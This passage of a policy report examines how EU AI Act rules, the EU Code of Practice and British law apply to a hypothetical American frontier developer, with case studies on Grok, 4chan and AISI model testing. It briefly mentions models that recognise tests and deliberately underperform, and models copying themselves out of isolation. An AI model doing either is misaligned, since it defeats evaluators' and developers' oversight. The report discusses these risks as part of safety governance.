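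Slaughter and May say the threshold may be both too wide and too narrow. As developers build more large models, the AI Office may have more than it can supervise. Meanwhile, a developer can train a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", a technique called distillation, and the student can pick up many of the teacher's abilities. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the teacher does not count towards the student's total. A specialised biology model could also be dangerous, but the systemic-risk rules do not apply to it if it is not general-purpose.

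The European Commission accepts that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. But developers can calculate in advance whether a model will cross the compute threshold, and they have little room to dispute the result. The Commission can designate some models that the threshold misses, though only after it has noticed them and gathered enough evidence. It cannot designate specialised models, because this power covers only general-purpose ones.

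### A representative with a duty to report

Article 54 requires Larkmoor's authorised representative to check that Larkmoor has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, and give the AI Office information on request. The Office can deal with the representative instead of Larkmoor.

If the representative has reason to think that Larkmoor is breaking the Act, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. An outside firm that takes this duty seriously would be a useful source of information for the AI Office, which has no access to Larkmoor's offices in San Francisco. But Article 54 does not stop a provider from appointing its own European subsidiary, which is unlikely to report its parent.

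### Copyright and training outside Europe

EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the copyright owner has opted out. A commercial developer then needs the owner's permission. Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for identifying and respecting these opt-outs.

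American developers mostly train their models outside the EU, and copyright law is normally territorial, so American law governs copying in California. The European Parliament and Council used recital 106 to apply the AI Act's copyright duty to any provider that places a model on the EU market, "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training took place. Their stated aim was to prevent developers from gaining a competitive advantage in Europe by training where copyright standards are lower.

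Whether the recital achieves this is disputed. Suppose a Danish newspaper has reserved its rights and Larkmoor copies its archive in California. On a broad reading of Article 53, Larkmoor must respect the reservation as a condition of selling in Europe. On a narrow reading, Larkmoor needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but the policy need not honour the reservation because that law does not apply to copying in California. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) treat it as an open question whether EU copyright law covers training abroad, and point out that a firm could move its training to exploit the uncertainty.

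The broad reading fits the lawmakers' evident purpose and resembles what Joanne Scott calls territorial extension, because a sale in the EU triggers the duty. However, it relies heavily on a recital. The Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret a law's articles, but does not let them override those articles or create duties on their own.

This question could affect products outside Europe more than most of the Act does. A developer can't easily remove the Danish archive from the European version of a trained model and leave it in the American one, so it would have to train two models or respect the reservation everywhere. For now, the AI Office puts only modest pressure on developers to do either, because it checks that a provider has a copyright policy and has published a summary of its training data, but doesn't examine individual works. The newspaper would have to sue under ordinary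 copyright law, which the Act leaves unchanged.

### When a model is on the European market

Under the Commission's guidelines, "placing on the market" has a broad meaning. A provider does this when it first offers a model in the EU through a programming interface, a cloud service or a download, copies it onto a customer's computers, or puts it inside its own chatbot or app. The provider's duties are the same in each case.

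The harder case is a model that reaches Europe inside another company's product. Suppose Larkmoor licenses its model only to an American software company, which builds it into an accounting program that it sells in Spain. The European Commission's default position is that Larkmoor has placed the model on the EU market and is its provider, even if Larkmoor has never dealt with a European customer.

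Larkmoor can avoid this by unequivocally ruling out both the distribution and use of the model in the EU and its integration into products meant for the EU market. If the software company sells the program in Spain anyway, the Commission treats that company as the provider of the model.

Under this rule, a developer can stay out of Europe, and someone is still responsible for any of its models that reach the European market. But the software company did not train the model and may never have had access to its parameters, so it can hardly document the training data or protect the model from theft. Unless Larkmoor helps, the company's only safe choices are to use another model or not sell in Spain. The rule may well be better at keeping such products out of Europe than at making them safe.

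Its legal basis is also open to challenge. A provider must have developed the model or had it developed, and a company that licenses a finished model has done neither. If the Commission pursued the software company, a court might hold that the company is the provider of the accounting program only, which would leave the model with no provider in reach. It is also unclear how a developer must express the exclusion, and whether a contract clause is enough if the developer knows its customers ignore it.

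### What the law leaves out

The European Parliament and Council excluded AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act, whether a state or a private company operates them. The Act does apply to a system that a firm also sells to civilians. The exclusion covers only systems, so Larkmoor still has duties for a model on general sale even if an army is among the buyers.

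The Act also excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A separate provision excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. In 2026, lawyers and researchers argued over how these exclusions apply to powerful models that a company keeps for its own use.

A developer that releases its model as open source is only partly exempt. To qualify, it must publish the model's parameters, architecture and information on its use, under a licence that lets others use, change and redistribute the model. It also must not charge for the model, including through paid technical support. It then doesn't have to prepare technical documentation or provide information to other firms, on the theory that openness already provides transparency. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of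 the training content, because published parameters reveal little about either.

A model with systemic risk gets no open-source exemption. Researchers may learn more about a dangerous model if it is open, but that doesn't make it less dangerous. The lawmakers also noted that safety measures may be harder to apply once anyone can download the model.

### Arranging to fall outside the law

Yew and colleagues looked for ways a company could obey the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. They call this "avoision", a mixture of avoidance and evasion. The Act had barely begun to apply, so they had little evidence of companies doing this and argued mainly from precedents elsewhere. When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, for example, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to produce similar crops that the rules did not cover.

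Several of their strategies concern the output rule. A company could run its system outside the EU and pass the results to an employee there, who makes the decision that affects a European. The company would then argue that Europeans receive a human decision, not an AI system's output. Ordinary software could also take the employee's place. In one example, AI models abroad label the speech, images and sound in a video, a simple rule-based program merges the labels, and only the merged label goes to Europe to improve a search engine.

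A court might not accept either arrangement, because lawmakers wrote the output rule to prevent circumvention. The arrangements are also of limited use to frontier developers, because they concern systems that operators keep outside Europe. Larkmoor can't sell Europeans direct access to its model and also claim that the model is not on the European market.

Yew and colleagues also suggest that deployers could move their servers out of the EU. This looks weaker, since point (b) of Article 2(1) depends on where the deployer is, not on where its servers are. Google made a similar argument against an Illinois law on biometric data, saying that the relevant conduct took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had uploaded the photographs in Illinois.

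The exemptions offer more promising ways to avoid the rules. A company could present commercial work as scientific research and move the results into products later. It could also call a model open-source while withholding the documentation that others need, or release one that few can run because it needs expensive hardware. It could market a product for schools as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education, hoping to avoid the high-risk rules for educational software.

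Most frontier models can't use the open-source exemption, because it doesn't cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations. This gives developers a reason to stay below the threshold. A developer could train a small model with just under that much compute and rely on distillation from a larger model for the rest of its capability. The Commission could still designate the small model as posing systemic risk if it learned what the model could do.

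### One American model, three routes to Lyon

Larkmoor's model took 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train, and Larkmoor is selling it in Europe for the first time.

Claire, a lawyer in Lyon, asks the chatbot on Larkmoor's website a question. Larkmoor has placed the model on the EU market and provides both the model and the chatbot, so it owes every duty in the table above, as well as the duties for systems, such as telling Claire that she is talking to a machine. Claire or her firm is a deployer if she uses the chatbot for her work, but she has no duties if she is planning a holiday.

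Claire might instead use a contract-drafting assistant from a software company in Marseille, which pays for access to Larkmoor's model and sells the assistant under its own name. Larkmoor remains the provider of the model and keeps all its duties for it, while the Marseille company is the provider of the assistant. If the company adapted the assistant to help judges decide cases, it would probably have to comply with the high-risk rules. Larkmoor would have to give it enough information about the model to do so.

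Larkmoor could also publish the model's parameters for free, and Claire could download them. This would still place the model on the market. Because training the model took more than 10^25 operations, Larkmoor would get no exemption and would have to test the model and mitigate its risks like any other provider in this class. For a smaller model under a suitable licence, it would mainly need the copyright policy and the summary of training content.

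If the Marseille company downloads the model and trains it further on French case law, it may become a provider too, but only for its own changes. The European Commission's rough threshold for becoming a provider this way is one third of the original training compute. For Larkmoor's model that is 6 × 10^24 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires, so in practice Larkmoor would remain the only provider.

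Downloads also limit what a regulator can achieve later. If the AI Office found a serious danger in the website or the programming interface, Larkmoor could fix it or shut off access within hours, but it cannot recall a file from Claire's laptop. If Larkmoor's licence had clearly excluded the EU and Claire had downloaded the model for private use anyway, there would be no European seller to take over as provider, and probably nobody would owe any duty for that copy.

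## 2023 to summer 2026: British laws and voluntary testing of foreign models

If Larkmoor sells the same model only in London, no British statute requires the company to test the model for dangerous capabilities or protect it from theft. The UK has no general law on AI. In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's government decided to leave AI to existing regulators and the laws they already enforced. For the most capable models it relied on persuasion, and from November 2023 it asked developers to let government scientists test them. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding rules for these models but had not introduced a bill by the summer of 2026.

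### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act applies to a foreign website or app that has "links with the United Kingdom". A service has such links if it has a significant number of British users (the Act doesn't define "significant number") or if Britain is one of its target markets. It also has them if people in Britain can use it and there are reasonable grounds to think its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them. The company doesn't need an office or a paying customer in the country. The government has estimated that the Act covers at least 100,000 services at home and abroad, according to Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*.

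Ofcom, which enforces the Act, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, when a company keeps failing to comply, Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it in the UK (Ofcom, 2026).

These powers reach far geographically but cover only certain kinds of service. Parliament wrote the Act for social networks, search engines and pornography sites. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that a chatbot is outside the Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography.

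Even a chatbot covered by the Act may be only partly regulated. If Larkmoor's chatbot searches the web and repeats instructions for an illegal weapon, the answer may count as search content, which the Act regulates. If the model produces the same instructions from its training in a private conversation, the Act's duties on illegal content don't apply. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* points out that the Act treats AI-generated posts like any others, so those duties do apply once a user posts the answer on a social network. This is an odd result for frontier safety, because keeping a dangerous answer private doesn't make it safer.

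### Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on his social network X. In late 2025, X users began asking it to undress people in photographs. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 images generated by Grok. More than half showed people in "minimal attire", and 2 per cent of those people appeared to be minors, according to Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, a figure that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample.

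Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, gave it four days to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later X said the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. X said it would also block users from generating new images of real people in underwear or swimwear, but only in places where such images are illegal.

According to The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use*, the editing ban was understood to apply to all users worldwide. The limit on new images applied only in some countries, including the UK. X therefore adopted a global standard and a regional one on the same day, in response to the same scandal.

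British law was probably only one of the reasons X adopted the global standard. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok the weekend before, the European Commission had criticised it sharply, and California's attorney general announced an investigation on the day X made its changes. Ofcom had not asked for a worldwide ban, and had said that the Act doesn't require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see. The regional limit is easier to connect with national laws, because X set it according to where those laws apply. It also fits the prediction that companies will split a product by region when doing so is cheap, since a location filter doesn't require a second model.

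A regional filter protects people poorly in this case because it depends on where the user is, not where the victim in the photograph is. The Media Leader noted that paying users in a country where the images are legal could, in theory, still make such images of someone in Britain.

The changes didn't fully work in Britain either. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cited reports that, the morning after the announcement, users in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear, and that the editing ban did not cover the Grok assistant inside X. Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when told that they had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026).

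Ofcom could investigate X because it is a social network, but it could not investigate xAI over illegal images that people made with the separate Grok service. It could only consider whether that service had adequate age checks for pornography. The ICO could investigate both companies, because data protection law covers the use of someone's photograph whether or not anybody shares the result. It opened an investigation on 3 February into Grok's development and deployment, and whether the companies built in safeguards against harmful images.

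Ofcom's researchers tested Grok on X from their own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. In October Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to illegal content. It had found that some accounts without a verified age could reach pornography on X, and X fixed this after Ofcom raised it. Nine months into the investigation, Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional finding on the images that prompted it, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

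The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that X had published three risk assessment reports without mentioning Grok. One classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that the reports should have covered Grok because of its corporate and technical links to X, though X might argue that it is a separate service. The Commission had not decided the case when she wrote in early December 2026, the week a new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. She doubts that adding rules is better than enforcing the existing ones.

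One victim, the Labour MP Jess Asato, asked the High Court in July 2026 to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Such an order could force xAI to change the product, whereas a fine only makes it more expensive not to.

### New powers over AI services

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers fill the gap that Grok exposed. Under section 216A, which it adds to the Online Safety Act, ministers can now make regulations to reduce the risk to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences". These are crimes that the Online Safety Act singles out, including terrorism, child sexual abuse and fraud. An AI service is any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, so ministers could cover almost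 every chatbot, including those that don't search the web.

Section 216A puts no duties on Larkmoor until ministers use it. They must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have already laid draft regulations, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Before the Act passed, Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, warned that chatbots would probably need tailored rules because the existing ones suit social media and search. He thought adding them would complicate a law he already considered too prescriptive.

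The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 separately lets ministers restrict children's access to online services or to particular features. It required a progress report by 29 July 2026 and regulations within 12 months of that report, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026). Unlike section 216A, this power can cover content that is harmful but legal.

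The Crime and Policing Act also created offences that apply immediately to companies as well as individuals. It is now a crime to make or supply a tool for creating intimate images of people, or a tool made or adapted to create images of child sexual abuse. This wording covers a general-purpose image model built for other uses less clearly than an app advertised as a way to undress people in images.

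Section 216A might help a little with frontier safety. Regulations could perhaps require a chatbot to refuse to help a terrorist make a weapon, which would overlap with one of the systemic risks in the EU's AI Act. But the power is about crimes that people commit with an online service, so it is a poor basis for rules about a model that escapes its developer's control or one that only the developer's staff can use.

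### Data protection, copyright and training abroad

The ICO has obtained changes from AI developers without a new law or a fine. According to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026), it announced in October 2026 that ten developers had changed how they handle personal data. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) describes these as commitments to improve, which are weaker evidence that practices have changed. The ICO's power over companies without British customers is less certain and depends partly on the Clearview appeal.

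British copyright law has much less influence over how foreign developers train their models. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI for copying millions of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI is based in London, but Getty found no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Copying abroad does not infringe British copyright, so Getty dropped that part of its claim during the trial in 2025.

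Getty then relied on the import rule in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, under which a company can be liable for knowingly importing an "infringing copy" even if it was made abroad. Getty argued that the trained model was such a copy, because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

In November 2025 the High Court judge Joanna Smith rejected this argument. She accepted that an intangible object such as a model could count as an "article" under the import rule. But she found that Stable Diffusion's parameters did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs, so the model was not an infringing copy, even though its developer had used copies to train it. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over early versions of the model that reproduced its watermarks. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on the import rule.

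On this reading of the law, Larkmoor can train on British photographs in California and sell the model in London without the training infringing copyright. EU lawmakers tried to prevent this in the EU through recital 106 of the AI Act, by attaching a copyright duty to the sale. British ministers have no comparable plan. Osborne Clarke reports that, after a long dispute between AI companies and creative industries, the government said it "no longer has a preferred option" for reform.

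### 4chan

X has at least answered Ofcom's letters, but the American message board 4chan refused to. Ofcom opened an investigation in June 2025 and demanded the site's assessment of illegal content and details of its revenue. 4chan did not supply them, and in October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 for each further day it did not respond, up to a limit.

By then 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, had sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. They argued that they had no presence in Britain, that the US Constitution protected their users' speech, and that a foreign regulator could not send binding orders to an American company by email. They asked the court to declare Ofcom's orders unenforceable in the United States. Ofcom argued that, as a public authority of a foreign state, it was immune from the suit.

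Even if 4chan won outright in Washington, it would still have duties under the Online Safety Act in Britain. A fine would be harder to collect, but Ofcom could still ask a British court to block the site. Blocking a message board does limited harm. Blocking a chatbot that British companies and hospitals use every day would hurt many people who had done nothing wrong, and a judge would have to consider whether the block was proportionate. Frontier developers are also less likely to follow 4chan's example because they have offices in London and British customers to keep.

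### Bletchley and the first promises of access

None of these laws lets British officials examine a frontier model on the grounds that it might be dangerous. Sunak tried to get this access by agreement. On 1 and 2 November 2023 he hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, the EU and others signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

On the second day a smaller group, without China, discussed testing. Several governments and leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, supported a plan for governments to help test models before and after release. The plan was not legally binding and didn't specify which versions a developer had to share, how long before release, or whether testers could see anything beyond the ordinary product.

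The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. The institute grew out of a task force the government had set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million, and it hired researchers from leading AI companies. It was not a regulator, according to its founding document. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the initials AISI and increasing its focus on crime and national security.

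The promises soon looked weak. In April 2024 the news site Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not given AISI access to their models before release. Google DeepMind had come closest to doing so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to do. The Bletchley plan was so vague that it was hard to tell whether anyone had broken a promise, and AISI had no remedy if they had.

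### What AISI has been able to test

AISI's access to models improved within months. Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. Later that year, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their results. By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, and in April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release.

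In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI reported that its testers had got around the safeguards of every system they had examined, but that doing so was getting harder. Between two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find a general way past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.

These tests have changed some products. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that it had responded by fixing software and changing its filters. Anthropic described similar work on its own filters. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, which had an interest in showing that the partnership worked. But a developer has little reason to limit a security fix to British users, so the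 fix will usually protect users everywhere. A voluntary British test may therefore change a frontier model in more countries than the Online Safety Act does.

AISI offers Larkmoor free testing by specialists who can draw on government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and a chance to find an embarrassing flaw before the public does. In return, Larkmoor gives up some time before launch and has to trust officials with an unreleased product. If it expects bad results, it can shorten the tests, hold back the version without safeguards, or decline altogether. The developers that AISI most needs to examine may therefore give it the least access. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British policy.

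AISI can easily test many Chinese models without permission because they are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run their trained parameters. But it gets access only when the public does, and by then nobody can recall the copies.

### The bill that did not arrive

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that month, which set out the government's plans for the session, said ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation but did not list a bill. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to turn the developers' voluntary commitments into legal duties and make AISI independent of ministers.

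The Guardian later described the planned bill as short and narrow. It would have required companies to hand over their large models for AISI to test. That is much less than the AI Act requires, and it would have cost developers less. Suppose Larkmoor earns $50 million a year in Britain. It would leave rather than spend $60 million on tests for the British market alone, although it would pay that much to keep $300 million of European business. Letting AISI test an existing model itself might cost Larkmoor a few million. Britain's smaller market is therefore a weaker argument against compulsory access than against a full copy of the EU's law.

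Ministers delayed the bill anyway. In February 2025, the Guardian reported that they wanted to avoid a conflict with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June, Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant waiting for the next King's Speech. This plan put a fairly modest power to test models in the same bill as copyright, one of the most bitterly disputed subjects in British technology policy.

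When the King opened Parliament on 13 May 2026, he announced 37 bills but no plans to regulate AI further. One of the bills, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would let companies test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules. Kyle's plan for compulsory testing had lapsed, and developers could still refuse testing by AISI. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, expected him to struggle to balance domestic priorities against growing geopolitical pressure.

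## 2025: the EU Code of Practice and who signed it

The Code of Practice details how developers can meet the AI Act's vague duties for general-purpose models. Companies that sign it, called signatories, commit to following it. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before those duties took effect. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while a much longer chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk.

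### How the experts wrote it

In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for what they called foundation models. The negotiators still put binding duties in the law but agreed that a code could describe how to meet them.

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent, unpaid experts to write the Code. The European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Developers had the best access, because the experts held special workshops for them. Other participants mostly attended large online meetings where few could speak. There was a case for this, since only developers could sign the Code and they knew the most about the technology, but it gave the regulated companies more influence than the people the rules were meant to protect.

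Nine of the experts wrote the safety chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2022 forecast of the AI Act's influence abroad. In a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote it with only about 5 to 15 companies in mind. They warn that the threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models, and urge the Commission to update it.

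### What changed between the drafts

The first draft, in November 2024, ran to 36 pages. The second, a month later, had 66 pages and added "key performance indicators" for checking whether companies kept their promises. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, the experts concentrated on streamlining and simplifying the text. The final version has no performance indicators and contains ten commitments on systemic risk, down from sixteen in the third draft.

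Much of this was only tidying; for example, the commitment to use outside evaluators moved to an appendix. But whistleblower protection became weaker. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who told the AI Office about systemic risks. In the final text, non-retaliation is one of seven examples of a "healthy risk culture". The experts' own statement lists whistleblower protection among the remaining legal gaps.

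The fiercest dispute was about fundamental rights. The first draft included large-scale discrimination in its list of systemic risks. The third draft made it optional for companies to assess various risks to rights and democracy. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that seven current and former MEPs who had negotiated the Act protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states, also signed.

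The letter called the change "dangerous, undemocratic" and a source of legal uncertainty. Its signatories argued that the experts had confused how a model enters the top tier with what its provider must then assess. They said that a model's capabilities help determine whether it falls into that tier, but once it does, the provider must assess every systemic risk it poses, including risks to fundamental rights. The experts also had some support in the Act, which defines systemic risk as risk "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models, because much weaker models can also discriminate against job applicants.

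The final text is a compromise. A signatory must consider risks to fundamental rights and democratic processes when it lists possible risks, but it decides for itself which of the listed risks are systemic. Leading MEPs responded fairly positively to the text.

### Following the safety chapter

If Larkmoor signs the Code, it first writes a safety and security framework, which explains how it will assess and reduce risks across all its models. The framework has to describe the levels of capability at which Larkmoor will add safeguards, and estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest level it has reached so far. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives a signatory four weeks to finish the framework after it notifies the Commission that a model has systemic risk. The framework must also be ready at least two weeks before the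 model's release.

Larkmoor then identifies the model's systemic risks. Every signatory has to assess four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

For each risk, Larkmoor tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art. A model can look harmless because the testers gave it too little time or no tools, or because it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Larkmoor therefore has to give its testers the version with the fewest safeguards, and the testers have to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as a plausible attacker. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

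Next, Larkmoor decides whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose it requires strong filters against biological misuse for any model that scores at least 60 per cent on a test of laboratory skills. The new model scores 54, but better prompting later raised earlier models' scores by up to 8 points, so the true figure could be 62. The Code requires a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty, so Larkmoor should add the filters now. If it can't make the risk acceptable, it must not release the model or continue developing or using it.

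This is the strictest promise in the Code, but the Code contains no figure for how much risk is too much. Larkmoor chose the test, the 60 per cent line and the size of the margin, and has to justify them to the AI Office, which may disagree.

Larkmoor also needs outside evaluators with no financial or managerial dependence on it. Government testers such as Britain's AISI could probably qualify. If so, a voluntary AISI test would help Larkmoor meet its commitments under the Code. Larkmoor can go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The second exception spares developers from repeating the whole process for every small or cheap version of a model. After release, Larkmoor has to give some independent researchers free access, and normally can't delay publication of their findings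 by more than 30 business days.

Under the Code, Larkmoor must protect the model's parameters from both outside thieves and its own staff. At a minimum, it must plan for an outside attack by about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. It has to plan for an attack by a foreign intelligence service, which could spend far more, only if it expects one. The Code also treats AI models as possible insider threats, so Larkmoor has to isolate its models to stop them copying themselves out. The Code doesn't require protection for a model if anyone can already download a more capable one.

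Larkmoor's deadline for first reporting an incident to the AI Office depends on the harm. It has two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The period starts when Larkmoor learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

### What the public can see

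The most important document is the model report, in which Larkmoor explains why it considers the model safe enough to release. The report has to include all relevant test results, at least five random samples of the model's answers from each test, and Larkmoor's plans for developing the model over the next six months. Larkmoor normally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

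| Information | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The full text, within five business days of approval by the company | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report | The full text, except for anything that national security law requires the company to remove | A summary, on the same condition |
| Outside evaluations | Any available reports, subject to confidentiality | Whatever the evaluators publish |
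| Serious incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days, then updates | Nothing under the Code |
| Detailed technical documentation | Copies on request | Nothing under the Code |

The public therefore depends heavily on the AI Office to notice a weak argument or a missing test. The experts who wrote the chapter wanted the Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people for this work. The national security exception could also matter for American developers if Washington classified the results of tests on weapons or cyberattacks.

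Larkmoor has to submit the model report to the AI Office by the day of release, but the Office doesn't approve it. If the Office accepts that Larkmoor is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, though it must still promptly send its reasons for releasing the model. Millions of people may therefore be using the model before an official reads the test results.

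### What signing gains in law

Some guides to the Act overstate the legal benefit of signing. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, says that following a code gives a "presumption of conformity", which would require a regulator to treat a company that followed the Code as complying with the Act until someone showed otherwise.

The Act gives this presumption only to companies that follow a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that an official standards body writes at the Commission's request. *Article 55.2* lets providers rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until such a standard exists. The Commission had not requested one for these models when the Code came out. Samwald and colleagues state in the Code's objectives that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The law firm DLA Piper also says in *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code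 of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) that companies following the Code do not get the presumption.

The European Commission found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, so signatories can use it to show how they comply. The Commission promises to focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it can take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to explain its own methods, for example by comparing them with the Code measure by measure, and may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

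The AI Office also promised that for the first year, until 2 August 2026, it would not treat signatories as breaking the Act merely because they had not yet implemented every commitment. It chairs a task force where signatories discuss how to apply the Code.

If Larkmoor broke a promise in the Code, the Commission would still have to show that it had breached the Act itself, though Larkmoor would be in a weak position after ignoring its own declared method of compliance. Larkmoor can withdraw its signature at any time, but its duties under the Act would remain.

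### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI were among the first 26 signatories. Anthropic and the French developer Mistral also signed. Meta refused, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no Chinese developer signed.

Anthropic said the Code reflected principles of transparency, safety and accountability that it had long supported. OpenAI presented its signature as part of its plans to expand in Europe, and urged the EU to do more for companies that build with AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said his company wanted to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's contact with industry.

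Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, openly worried that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe, particularly if they departed from EU copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July that the company would not sign the Code. He said it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Earlier that month, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years, although Mistral later signed the Code.

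xAI said that the safety chapter promoted AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would badly harm innovation. It called the copyright rules an overreach. Under that chapter, signatories have to obey machine-readable instructions that tell web crawlers to stay away, and must not get around paywalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For a company that signs, this partly settles whether European opt-outs matter when it trains in California. It has promised to respect them when it crawls the web, whatever a court might decide about the Act.

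The Act lets providers of less advanced models skip the safety chapter, but has no rule for a company that wants to sign only that chapter. The Commission accepted xAI's signature on it anyway. The Act still applies to what each company declined to sign, so xAI has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright, and Meta, which refused to sign any of the code, has to do the same for all its duties.

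An earlier version of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 full signatories, but by September 2026 the Commission listed 21. Eight small organisations were no longer listed and one had joined. All the large American signatories remained, xAI was still listed for one chapter, and Meta was still absent.

### New rules or existing practice?

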